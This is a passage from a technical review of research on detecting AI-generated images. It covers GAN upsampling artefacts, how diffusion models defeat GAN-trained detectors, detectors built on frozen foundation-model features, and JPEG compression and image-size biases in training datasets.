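| Gap = 0.4 × sum of neighbours | 4, 4, 6, 5.6, 8, 5.6, 6, 4 | 43.2 | 6.3 | 0 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The ideal filter removes the copy completely and gives a smooth wave. Repeating each sample (nearest-neighbour upsampling) leaves a remnant at three cycles. Averaging the neighbours leaves a smaller remnant but also weakens the genuine wave, from 8 to 6.8. The filter in the last row has slightly wrong weights, which make the new samples too low on average. The strength of 4.8 at four cycles measures the resulting alternation between original and new samples. On an even patch with a value of 10, the same filter would produce 10, 8, 10, 8 and so on.

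In an image, this alternation runs both across and down and looks like a faint checkerboard. Many GANs use transposed convolution, in which the filter's weights are learned during training and may not suppress the copy. Zhang and colleagues found the trace in a generated face as bright spots at a quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height. They attribute these spots to two successive upsampling steps. GANs with a fixed filter left weaker traces.

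Enlarging a photograph in an editing program can also leave such a pattern, so the trace is evidence of upsampling, but not necessarily of a generator. In *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?*, Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) excluded the real portraits in CelebA-HQ, a popular dataset, from their tests for a related reason. A GAN had enlarged those portraits from smaller photographs.

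### Evidence that upsampling caused the traces

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of four GANs trained on photographs of dogs. The averages often showed a grid of peaks that was absent from the average for real photographs. The peaks alone do not establish the cause, so Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom photographs that differed only in the upsampling filter. They then tried to detect the images with a simple linear classifier, which can only weigh and add up its inputs:

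| Upsampling filter | Accuracy from frequencies | Accuracy from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 98.2% | 74.8% |
| Bilinear, StyleGAN's usual filter | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| Binomial, a broader smoothing filter | 84.2% | 52.6% |

Smoother filters made the fakes harder to detect, as the upsampling explanation predicts. The traces remained even with the smoothest filter, and a CNN still separated all three sets from real photographs perfectly.

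In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) reduced each image's spectrum to a single curve of strength against frequency. In their tests, transposed convolution added too much energy at high frequencies, while interpolation followed by a filter left too little. A simple classifier given only this curve separated real from generated faces with 100% accuracy on two datasets, but its accuracy was 85% on single frames from face-swap videos. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) also found that the highest frequencies did not fade as they do in photographs, but heavy compression hid the difference for some types of generator.

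The two 2020 studies differ on how long such traces would last. Frank and colleagues expected their method to remain usable because every GAN of the time had to turn a small set of numbers into a large image. They tried penalising unnatural spectra during training, but the penalty either had no effect or made the training collapse. Durall and colleagues succeeded with a similar penalty. They found that filters of three by three pixels could not correct the spectrum, but that placing three layers of five-by-five filters at the end of the generator largely removed the distortion. Their result is the stronger evidence on this point because one working remedy shows that the trace can be avoided.

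Upsampling also does not fully explain why the detector of Wang and colleagues generalised. If the periodic trace were all that mattered, a detector built to find it should transfer at least as well. Zhang and colleagues had built one using a system called AutoGAN, which passes real photographs through a generator trained to reproduce them. The copies show the same scenes but carry upsampling traces. A classifier trained on the spectra of real and reconstructed horse photographs reached an average accuracy of 94.0% on fakes from CycleGAN, although its training data included none of them. But when Wang and colleagues tested the AutoGAN spectrum classifier on their 11 models, its mean AP was only 76.5, with 68.6 on StyleGAN and 39.0 on DeepFake. Frank and Holz later trained a ResNet-50 on frequencies instead of pixels, using eight of the ProGAN categories. Its best mean AP was 82.4, compared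 with 91.2 for the best pixel version.

Colour may account for part of the remainder. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) developed a measure of which internal features contribute to a detector's success on unfamiliar generators and found that colour was critical. Upsampling is a well-supported cause of traces in GAN images, but the detector probably used other clues too.

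A trace that all GANs share cannot show which of them made an image, but Frank and colleagues also found differences between GANs. They trained a small CNN to sort images into five groups, real photographs and the output of four GANs, and it correctly classified 99.6% of bedroom images and 99.1% of face images. Every test image belonged to one of the five groups, so the experiment does not show how the CNN would classify images from a fifth GAN. When about half of the bedroom images were blurred, accuracy fell to 61.4%, but including blurred images in the training data raised it to 93.6%.

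### Accuracy at a fixed threshold

The AP scores don't measure how often the detector classified images correctly. The appendix to the 2019 preprint of the 2020 paper, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, reports that accuracy at a fixed threshold was 70.2% on BigGAN and 53.5% on DeepFake. The detector with light augmentation had AP scores of 84.5 on BigGAN and 89.0 on DeepFake.

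Gragnaniello and colleagues examined the problem in more detail. They compared seven detectors, all trained on the ProGAN dataset of Wang and colleagues, and tested them on about 39,000 GAN images. Besides accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, they measured the share of fakes that each detector caught when the threshold allowed a false positive rate of 5%. They also built a modified version of the detector by Wang and colleagues, which the right-hand columns show:

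| Test generator | Original: accuracy | Original: fakes caught | Modified: accuracy | Modified: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 75.9% | 73.9% | 93.7% | 93.1% |
| StyleGAN2 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 92.2% | 88.8% |
| BigGAN | 59.2% | 45.2% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| CycleGAN | 77.4% | 80.5% | 90.3% | 81.5% |
| StarGAN | 84.3% | 89.4% | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| RelGAN | 63.6% | 56.0% | 92.8% | 86.6% |
| GauGAN | 82.5% | 86.3% | 93.6% | 93.5% |

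Changing the threshold would only partly fix the detector's poor accuracy on BigGAN. At the threshold with 5% false positives, it would detect only 45.2% of the fakes, and balanced accuracy would rise from 59.2% to (45.2 + 95)/2, or 70.1%. In a collection of 10,000 images that included 100 BigGAN fakes, it would flag about 45 of the fakes and 495 real images.

Gragnaniello and colleagues made a small change to ResNet-50, which normally halves the resolution of its input in the first layer. This saves computation but loses fine detail. They removed the step, following a network designed to find messages hidden in images, a task that also depends on very faint pixel patterns. Accuracy on low-resolution ProGAN images dropped from 99.3% to 94.7%, a modest loss compared with the gains elsewhere.

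They also compressed and resized the test images. Detectors trained with augmentation held up relatively well under compression, as Wang and colleagues had found earlier, but shrinking images to half their size had what Gragnaniello and colleagues call "catastrophic effects". The alternating row from the filter example illustrates why, because averaging each pair in 10, 8, 10, 8 gives 9, 9, which removes the pattern.

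Gragnaniello and colleagues concluded that reliable detection of GAN images was still very far off. Within months of the original paper, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring had reached a similar conclusion about generated faces in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020). Setting a better threshold was not a simple fix, because the right threshold varies widely from GAN to GAN (*Towards Universal GAN Image Detection*, 2021).

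### The 2021 reproduction

Frank and Holz rebuilt the detector from scratch to test whether the original results could be reproduced. They trained it on the original ProGAN images and tested it on ForenSynths. Without augmentation, its mean AP was 89.7, almost the same as the original 90.1.

With heavy augmentation, Frank and Holz's first attempt had a mean of 93.8, compared with 90.8 in the original, because they had misunderstood the augmentation procedure. Wang and colleagues had decided separately whether to blur and whether to compress each image, which left about a quarter of the images unchanged. Frank and Holz had applied both changes to half of the images and neither to the other half. After they corrected this, the mean was 91.4.

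Some individual scores varied between runs. In three runs of the corrected version, AP ranged from 84.8 to 90.7 on SITD, from 72.6 to 78.3 on SAN and from 72.4 to 76.1 on DeepFake. The original scores for SAN (63.9) and DeepFake (66.3) were below those of all three new runs. Heavy augmentation still clearly lowered AP on both, since the reproduction without augmentation scored 87.2 on SAN and 98.4 on DeepFake, but the exact size of the drop in the original table deserves little weight.

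The reproduction also qualified the finding about training categories, because more categories helped only in combination with augmentation. With Frank and Holz's first version of heavy augmentation, mean AP rose from 84.3 with two categories to 93.8 with 20. Without augmentation, it was 90.4 with two and 89.7 with 20, so augmentation lowered mean AP when there were only two categories.

Frank and Holz then trained a detector only on cat and horse images from StyleGAN2, a newer model than ProGAN, and it transferred much less well. Without augmentation, its mean AP was 76.2, compared with 86.4 for a detector trained on ProGAN cats and horses. With heavy augmentation, the gap widened to 74.2 compared with 87.6. They suggest that ProGAN has more in common with the test generators because most of those are also older, and they warn that users may have to keep adding new generators to the training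 data.

Gragnaniello and colleagues got a very different result with StyleGAN2. Their modified detector, trained on images from 23 StyleGAN2 models, was between 90.8% and 99.9% accurate on every GAN they tested. The two studies used different networks and test sets, and Frank and Holz note that more categories might have improved their result. Frank and Holz's experiment is therefore weak evidence that StyleGAN2 images are a poor basis for training. It does show that the 2020 detector succeeded partly because of a fortunate choice of training generator.

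### What the ten other generators had in common

The ten unfamiliar models differed in purpose, training data and training method. Five of them were not GANs. CRN and IMLE learned without a competing second network, SITD and SAN improve existing photographs, and DeepFake generates faces with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This variety makes the transfer more impressive than it would have been across ten similar GANs. But all ten models alternate upsampling and convolution, so the experiment measured transfer within one family of generators. Wang and colleagues selected only such models because this design was by far the most common at the time.

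"CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now" also reports that the detector worked without retraining on StyleGAN2, which appeared after the paper's first draft. However, StyleGAN2 belonged to the same family as the GAN used for training. The title includes "for now" because later generators might not share the flaws of those in the test, and the detector later did poorly on many diffusion models.

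## What happened when diffusion models replaced GANs

The generators in the 2020 test turned an input directly into a picture, whereas a diffusion model produces its picture gradually. During training, the software mixes random noise ε into a real image x₀:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

a_t is close to 1 at the first step and falls almost to 0 by the last, often step 1,000. A pixel with a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.5 + 0.1ε when a_t is 0.99, and about 0.05 + ε when a_t is 0.01. The network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing some of the predicted noise each time.

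### GAN-trained detectors on diffusion images

In late 2022, two groups tested whether detectors trained on GAN images could recognise diffusion images. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, took detectors trained only on ProGAN and ran them on 1,000 images from each of 12 generators and on 5,000 real images. The table shows CNNSpot, the 2020 detector, and the modified version by Gragnaniello and colleagues, which keeps full resolution in its first layer:

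| Generator | Type | CNNSpot: accuracy | CNNSpot: AUC | Modified: accuracy | Modified: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (training) | GAN | 99.9% | 100 | 99.9% | 100 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 74.0% | 97.3 | 98.1% | 99.9 |
| StyleGAN3 | GAN | 58.3% | 95.1 | 91.2% | 99.5 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 66.3% | 94.4 | 95.6% | 99.1 |
| EG3D | GAN | 59.2% | 96.7 | 99.4% | 100 |
| Taming Transformers | Transformer with a GAN-trained decoder | 51.2% | 66.5 | 73.5% | 96.6 |
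| DALL-E Mini | Transformer with a GAN-trained decoder | 51.7% | 60.6 | 70.4% | 95.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | 50.3% | 85.8 | 51.9% | 94.9 |
| GLIDE | Diffusion | 51.1% | 62.6 | 58.6% | 86.4 |
| Latent Diffusion | Diffusion | 51.0% | 62.5 | 58.2% | 91.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | Diffusion | 50.9% | 65.9 | 62.1% | 92.9 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 50.6% | 56.3 | 51.2% | 57.4 |

The modified detector was more than 90% accurate on every GAN but less than 63% accurate on every diffusion model. On DALL-E 2, its AUC of 94.9 suggests that the low accuracy came from a badly placed threshold, but on ADM its scores barely separated generated images from real ones. The test also favoured the detector, because the real images had been JPEG-compressed and the generated ones had not.

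The generators in this comparison had learned from different kinds of pictures, which could affect the results. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, removed that difference by using five GANs and five diffusion models that had all learned from the same collection of bedroom photographs. Each test had 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. Besides AUC, they measured the share of fakes caught when the threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1%:

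| Generator | CNNSpot: AUC | CNNSpot: fakes caught | Modified: AUC | Modified: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| StyleGAN | 98.7 | 81.4% | 100 | 100% |
| ProjectedGAN | 94.8 | 49.1% | 100 | 99.3% |
| Diffusion-StyleGAN2 | 99.9 | 97.9% | 100 | 100% |
| Diffusion-ProjectedGAN | 93.8 | 43.3% | 99.9 | 99.2% |
| DDPM | 85.2 | 14.2% | 96.5 | 39.1% |
| IDDPM | 81.6 | 10.6% | 94.3 | 25.7% |
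| ADM | 68.3 | 3.4% | 77.8 | 5.2% |
| PNDM | 79.0 | 9.2% | 91.6 | 16.6% |
| Latent Diffusion | 78.7 | 7.4% | 96.7 | 42.1% |

Diffusion-StyleGAN2 and Diffusion-ProjectedGAN are GANs despite their names, because they use diffusion noise only to improve training. On the five actual diffusion models, the modified detector had a mean AUC of 91.4 but caught only 25.7% of the fakes. It caught 2.8% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.3% of those from Midjourney 5, two popular text-to-image systems.

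### The traces that diffusion models leave

Both groups looked for the periodic traces that upsampling leaves in GAN images. Corvi and colleagues applied a denoising filter f to each image X and kept the residual, R = X − f(X). They averaged the residuals of 1,000 images from the same generator. Scene details and random noise mostly cancel out in the average, while a pattern in the same place in every image remains. The spectra of these averages had strong peaks for all the GANs and for GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, but much weaker peaks for ADM and DALL-E 2.

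Among the diffusion models that Ricker and colleagues examined, only Latent Diffusion left a clearly visible grid. Like the most common inpainting models, it uses a decoder to produce the final pixels. The decoder was trained partly against a second network, as a GAN's generator is, which could explain why its grid resembles those left by GANs. The other four diffusion models also use upsampling, so upsampling does not always leave a visible grid.

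All five diffusion models shared a different flaw. Their images contained too little energy at the highest frequencies, which carry the finest detail. Ricker and colleagues tracked the spectrum of ADM's images through the 1,000 steps of generation. It came closest to the spectrum of real photographs about ten steps before the end, when the picture still contained visible noise. The remaining steps removed the noise but also too much of the fine detail.

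They suspect the training objective is responsible. Diffusion models usually minimise the squared error between the true and the predicted noise, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², with equal weight on every step. The last steps of generation determine the fine detail, and their noise is the hardest to predict because little of it is left in the image. An objective aimed at matching the full distribution of real images would give these steps more weight, but it is difficult to train with and tends to produce less attractive pictures. Using more denoising steps reduced the shortfall, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

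Visible peaks predicted detectability poorly. CNNSpot had a higher AUC on DALL-E 2, which has weak peaks, than on GLIDE, Latent Diffusion or Stable Diffusion. A detector may respond only to traces that resemble those in its training images.

### How "real" became a catch-all class

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, checked whether CNNSpot's accuracies near 50% came from random guessing or from giving every image the same label. They measured its accuracy on real and generated images separately:

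| Test generator | Real images labelled real | Generated images labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion (a version of ADM) | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E Mini | 99.6% | 4.9% |

CNNSpot labelled almost all images from the last three generators as real. Ojha and colleagues then plotted the features that the network computes just before it classifies an image. ProGAN's fakes formed one dense cluster. The other cluster contained both real photographs from two collections and images from Latent Diffusion, so the network had no distinct representation of a real photograph. They call "real" a "sink class", meaning that the network puts any image there if it lacks the trace found in the training fakes.

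Ordinary training can easily produce this result. Suppose a network measures the strength g of ProGAN's grid, from 0 to 1, and computes the logit 10g − 5. A ProGAN image with g = 1 scores 0.993, and a photograph with g = 0 scores 0.007. Both scores are nearly perfect, so further training does little to make the network learn anything else about photographs. A diffusion image without that grid also has g = 0, so it gets the same score as the photograph.

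Ojha and colleagues saw no GAN-like grid in the average spectrum of Latent Diffusion images, although the two earlier studies found periodic traces there. This disagreement doesn't undermine Ojha and colleagues' explanation, which requires only that the trace differ from ProGAN's. A badly placed threshold didn't fully account for CNNSpot's errors. Even when they chose the best threshold for each test set, its accuracy on the diffusion models and DALL-E Mini was only between 60% and 70%.

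### Classifying with a frozen image-text model

To address this, Ojha and colleagues used features from CLIP, a model that had not been trained to separate real images from fakes. OpenAI had trained it to match 400 million images with their captions. The version they used has a vision transformer that divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and it turns the whole image into a list of 768 numbers, called a feature vector. They kept CLIP frozen, leaving its weights unchanged, and tried two simple classifiers on the feature vectors.

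The nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It stores the feature vectors of the real and ProGAN images from the 2020 training set. For a new image x with feature vector φ(x), it finds the closest stored fake f and the closest stored real image r, measuring the distance d by the angle between vectors. The image counts as fake if

min d(φ(x), φ(f)) < min d(φ(x), φ(r))

For example, an image at a distance of 0.12 from the closest fake image and 0.15 from the closest real one gets the label "fake". A variant takes a vote among several neighbours. The linear classifier instead learns one weight for each of the 768 numbers.

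Neither method can adapt the features to ProGAN's trace. CLIP's features describe many properties of an image, and some that have nothing to do with GANs may still separate diffusion images from photographs. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers alongside CNNSpot and a CLIP transformer whose weights Ojha and colleagues did retrain. All four had only ProGAN fakes to learn from:

| Test generator | CNNSpot | CLIP, retrained | Frozen CLIP, nine nearest neighbours | Frozen CLIP, linear |
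|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 59.0% | 60.6% | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| Guided diffusion | 51.9% | 50.7% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Latent Diffusion, 200 steps | 51.3% | 50.7% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Latent Diffusion, stronger text guidance | 51.9% | 51.0% | 72.0% | 73.8% |
| GLIDE | 54.4% | 52.2% | 89.1% | 79.1% |
| DALL-E Mini | 52.3% | 53.2% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| CRN | 87.6% | 64.1% | 69.3% | 59.5% |
| IMLE | 94.1% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 72.0% |

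Across the unseen diffusion models and DALL-E Mini, an autoregressive model that generates images piece by piece, mean AP rose from 75.5 for the best version of CNNSpot to 90.6 with nearest neighbours and 95.0 with the linear classifier. Accuracy rose from 53–58% to more than 80%. However, the frozen features did worse than CNNSpot on CRN and IMLE, two older models that turn layouts into street scenes. The linear classifier's AP was above 96 on both, so the main problem there was the threshold.

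The method also produced more false alarms. In the Latent Diffusion tests, the nine-neighbour classifier labelled 92.4% of real images correctly, compared with 99.6% for CNNSpot. Its overall accuracy was 91.3%, which implies that it caught about 90% of the fakes. In a collection of 10,000 images with 100 fakes, it would find about 90 of them and wrongly flag about 750 real images, so most of its alarms would be false. The classifier is still a large improvement over a detector that misses nearly all the fakes.

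Ojha and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training on Latent Diffusion and testing on GANs. The linear classifier on frozen CLIP features had a mean AP of 97.3, compared with 60.2 for a fully trained CNN. CLIP's features must therefore contain some property that separates both kinds of fake from real images, but the researchers could not say what it was.

### Training on generators in order of release

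A company that runs a detector can add new generators to its training data as they appear. Epstein, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), using 14 generators from June 2020 to March 2023 and 570,221 images. They started with a ResNet-50, the same CNN design as CNNSpot, and added one generator at a time in order of release. After each addition, they continued training on all the images added so far and tested the detector on every generator, including those not yet added.

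Once a generator was in the training data, the CNN detected at least 96% of its images, and it continued to detect images from earlier generators. It was less reliable on generators released after those it was trained on. With only two diffusion models in the training data, it separated GLIDE's images from real ones with a perfect AUC but labelled just 15% of GLIDE's images fake. GLIDE generates pixels directly with a similar type of network, so the failure came from the classification threshold, not from a lack of useful features. Once the training data included the fifth generator, DALL-E 2, AUC on the next release was usually 0.98 or higher.

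Epstein and colleagues conclude that a detector's performance drops substantially when the generator's architecture undergoes a major change. Their clearest evidence comes from the move from generating pixels directly to latent diffusion with a separate decoder. Adding the first latent diffusion model to the training data markedly improved the detector's AUC on that model's descendants, including Stable Diffusion, and on Midjourney, whose design is secret. By contrast, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.98 on DiT before training on it, even though DiT replaced the usual convolutional network inside a diffusion model with a transformer.

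The detector had relatively low accuracy on the last generator, Adobe Firefly, even after training on the other 13. Epstein and colleagues infer that Firefly differs significantly from them, but Adobe had not published its architecture, so outsiders could not tell which difference was responsible. Adding Midjourney 3 to the training data improved accuracy on versions 4 and 5, which suggests a large change after version 2, but this effect is also unexplained.

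### Convolution or training data?

These failures could come from the CNN itself or from the way researchers trained it. The architecture could be at fault because a CNN's filters combine evidence from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can compare distant parts of an image in its first layer. In tests by Ojha and colleagues, a linear classifier did better on features from CLIP's transformer than on features from CLIP's ResNet-50. But the transformer was also the larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of convolution.

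A closer comparison came from Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. They used DINOv3, a family of models that learned from images without captions and that includes both transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. These are the mean AUC scores over ten generators, including the one used for training:

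| Size | CNN (ConvNeXt) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| Large | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | not tested | 98.8 |

The transformers led by 1.4 and 2.6 points at the two shared sizes, so architecture seems to matter somewhat. But a frozen CNN trained on a single diffusion model transferred well to most of the others, which suggests that convolution isn't the main obstacle.

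The first evidence that training is to blame comes from the retrained CLIP transformer in the table above. It failed on diffusion images, as CNNSpot did, and its average accuracy across all test sets was lower, at 60.6% compared with 64.7%. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a classifier trained on CLIP features. Fakes from different generators formed separate clusters, which suggests that the classifier had learned features specific to each generator instead of features they shared.

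CNNs can also detect diffusion images once their training data include some. Ricker and colleagues retrained CNNSpot's network separately on each of their ten generators. The version trained only on ADM caught more than 90% of the fakes from each of the other four diffusion models at a false positive rate of 1%. A version trained on all five diffusion models caught 94.3% of GAN images, while one trained on all five GANs caught only 26.3% of diffusion images. Ricker and colleagues suggest that GAN traces are so easy to learn that a network trained on them doesn't learn other clues, whereas a network trained on diffusion images has to learn clues that both types share.

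Other experiments show much weaker transfer. Corvi and colleagues trained the modified CNN on Latent Diffusion and tested it on resized and compressed images. It was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion, which works in nearly the same way, but only 62.5% on GLIDE, 52.9% on ADM, 52.0% on ProGAN and 50.4% on DALL-E 2. Averaging its output with the ProGAN-trained version's and recalibrating with four sample images per generator raised mean accuracy to 87.8%, but accuracy was still only 70.8% on ADM and 66.9% on DALL-E 2. Ojha and colleagues also found that a fully trained CNN transferred poorly from Latent Diffusion to GANs. The bedroom experiment was easier because every training and test image showed the same kind of scene, so its 94.3% is probably close to the best case.

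Pretraining has a larger effect than the choice between a CNN and a transformer. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same classifier on several frozen models, using images from five unseen generators. Mean AUC was 98.8 for DINOv3, 88.1 for CLIP and 71.9 for I-JEPA, which is also a transformer but learned by predicting missing parts of an image's representation. Even the strongest transformer, DINOv3, can generalise less well after training on a narrow set of fakes. The researchers trained small additions to it and picked the version that scored best on held-out images from the training collection. AUC on the unseen generators fell to 95.0, though it was 99.9 on that collection. Picking the version with images from a separate source raised AUC on the unseen generators to 99.7.

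Exposure to AI-generated images during pretraining does not explain all of the large models' success. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that captions can identify a picture as AI-generated, which would teach an image-text model the distinction directly. But CLIP recognised Latent Diffusion images in 2023 even though it is older than that generator. Cozzolino and colleagues also tested two generators from November 2025 and January 2026, after DINOv3's release, and the largest transformer had an AUC of 100 on both.

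They also tested which clues these detectors use. They added noise to real photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which produced near-identical copies that the detectors often flagged as fake. Then they swapped frequency bands between each photograph and its copy. The detectors' results depended mostly on which image supplied the low frequencies, whereas earlier detectors had relied on high frequencies. Passing photographs through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder raised the DINOv3 detector's false positive rate only from 2.1% to 4.5%, whereas Corvi2023 had flagged most re-encoded photographs in the inpainting study. The frequency test covered only copies from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so other generators may leave different clues.

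On balance, the evidence suggests that detectors failed mainly because the entire network was trained on fakes from one or a few similar generators, and only slightly because of convolution. Frozen features reduce the problem, but detectors still need updating. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) extended the release-order test to 27 generators, up to August 2024. Its lightly tuned CLIP transformer reached an average accuracy of 92.2% only after it was updated with samples from new generators. Large pretrained vision transformers, especially DINOv3, now lead the field, and most final entries in the *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) were transformer-based.

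## Compression and resizing, as a false clue in training and a cause of error in use

Most photographs online are JPEG files, and many websites recompress and shrink the pictures that users post. If the real images in a training set are JPEGs and the fakes are not, a detector can learn to recognise compression instead of AI generation. Even a properly trained detector can fail in use, because compression and resizing can erase the traces it needs.

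### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG software divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels. For each block it computes 64 frequency coefficients, each giving the strength of one fixed wave pattern. The patterns range from an even tone to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. The software divides each coefficient by a number called the step and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the image, a program multiplies each stored number by its step and adds up the waves. The steps are generally larger for rapid patterns, which viewers barely notice, and they grow as the quality setting falls from 100 towards 1.

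A faint pattern disappears if its coefficients are smaller than half a step. Take a grey block in which every row reads 10, 8, 10, 8 and so on, like the alternation that a slightly wrong upsampling filter produced in the earlier example. Besides the average brightness, only four coefficients differ from zero. With the standard table of steps, they fare as follows:

| Half-waves across the block | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
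|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Step at quality 95 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Stored number at quality 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step at quality 87 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Stored number at quality 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At quality 95, the decoded row is still 10, 8, 10, 8, but at quality 87 every pixel becomes 9 and the file contains no trace of the alternation.

Shrinking an image can erase the same alternation by averaging neighbouring pixels. Many detectors shrink every image to a fixed size before analysing it, so they can erase this evidence themselves. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, therefore built a detector with one branch that examines patches at full resolution.

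Compression also adds traces that a CNN can learn to recognise. The coefficients of a decoded JPEG cluster around multiples of their quantisation steps, and neighbouring blocks may not join smoothly.

### File history as a clue in GenImage

*GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,331,167 real photographs and 1,350,000 fakes from eight generators. The photographs came from ImageNet, and the fakes covered the same 1,000 classes so that their content would match. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's images and test it on all eight. A ResNet-50 trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images was 99.9% accurate on that generator and 98.2% on Wukong, a Chinese text-to-image model, but only 54.9% on Midjourney.

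The photographs and the fakes matched in content but differed in file format, compression and size. The photographs were JPEGs of many sizes, mostly compressed at quality 96. The fakes were uncompressed PNG files, and each generator's images had a fixed size: 1,024 pixels square for Midjourney, 512 for Stable Diffusion and Wukong, 256 for ADM, GLIDE and VQDM, and 128 for BigGAN. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether ResNet-50 detectors had learned these differences.

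They first compressed the test images. At quality 95, mean accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was only 53.9%. The detectors still rarely flagged a real image, but they missed most of the fakes. This result is ambiguous, because compression might simply have destroyed the traces of synthesis. Grommelt and colleagues therefore ran a second test with real photographs only, using uncompressed portraits from a dataset called FFHQ. The detector trained on Midjourney labelled the portraits real at these rates:

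| Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 99.95% | 100% |

A photograph has no traces of synthesis for compression to remove, so the detector must have been using compression itself as a sign that an image was real. Without compression, it wrongly flagged almost one in five real portraits as AI-generated.

Grommelt and colleagues tested for an effect of size by measuring accuracy on real photographs of different dimensions. The BigGAN detector classified most photographs correctly but did badly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, close to the 128-pixel sides of BigGAN's images. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because most of the photographs were about as large as the Stable Diffusion fakes.

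Grommelt and colleagues then removed the differences. For the first correction, they trained only on photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the fakes to the same quality. For the second, they also chose photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side, to match the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table gives mean accuracy:

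| Detector and test | Original training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, test images at quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% (compression matched) |
| ResNet-50, test images at quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% (compression matched) |
| ResNet-50, test images at quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% (compression matched) |
| ResNet-50, all eight generators | 71.7% | 82.7% (compression and size matched) |
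| Swin-T, a transformer, all eight generators | 74.1% | 85.8% (compression and size matched) |

The corrected detectors gained about 11 points across generators with less than a quarter of the training data. The comparison is imperfect because Grommelt and colleagues compressed the uncompressed test images at quality 96 for these detectors. The three training generators are also closely related. Still, the pattern of gains and losses fits the explanation. Accuracy on some unfamiliar generators rose by as much as 41 points, but transfer from Stable Diffusion to Wukong fell by about 7, which suggests that their shared image size had inflated the original result.

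Matching the compression alone also slightly improved transfer. This may seem odd, because the same difference in format existed in all eight subsets and should have helped detectors on all of them. Grommelt and colleagues offer two explanations. Without the easy clue, a detector may have to learn traces of synthesis that more generators share. Alternatively, diffusion models trained on JPEGs may imitate compression traces, in which case the original detectors had learned to tell genuine compression from one generator's imitation of it. Their experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

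Grommelt and colleagues list the same mismatch as in GenImage for the datasets of Ojha and colleagues, Ricker and colleagues, and Epstein and colleagues. In 2020, Wang and colleagues saved their real images as PNGs, but most had previously been JPEGs. The mismatch would tend to raise scores, so some of the high accuracies in these studies may be overstated, but it casts little doubt on the failures they reported.

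DIRE, a detector from 2023, compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Its developers reported nearly perfect accuracy, but this prominent result was probably an artefact of file format. According to *RIGID* (2024), an earlier analysis attributed it to a dataset that stored real images as JPEGs and generated ones as PNGs.

### Matching real and fake training data

Random JPEG compression during training, which Wang and colleagues used to make their detector more robust, reduces the false clue but does not remove it. The photographs and fakes then overlap more in quality, but the photographs are compressed twice and the fakes only once. As Grommelt and colleagues note, a second compression changes an image again, so a detector could learn to recognise double compression.

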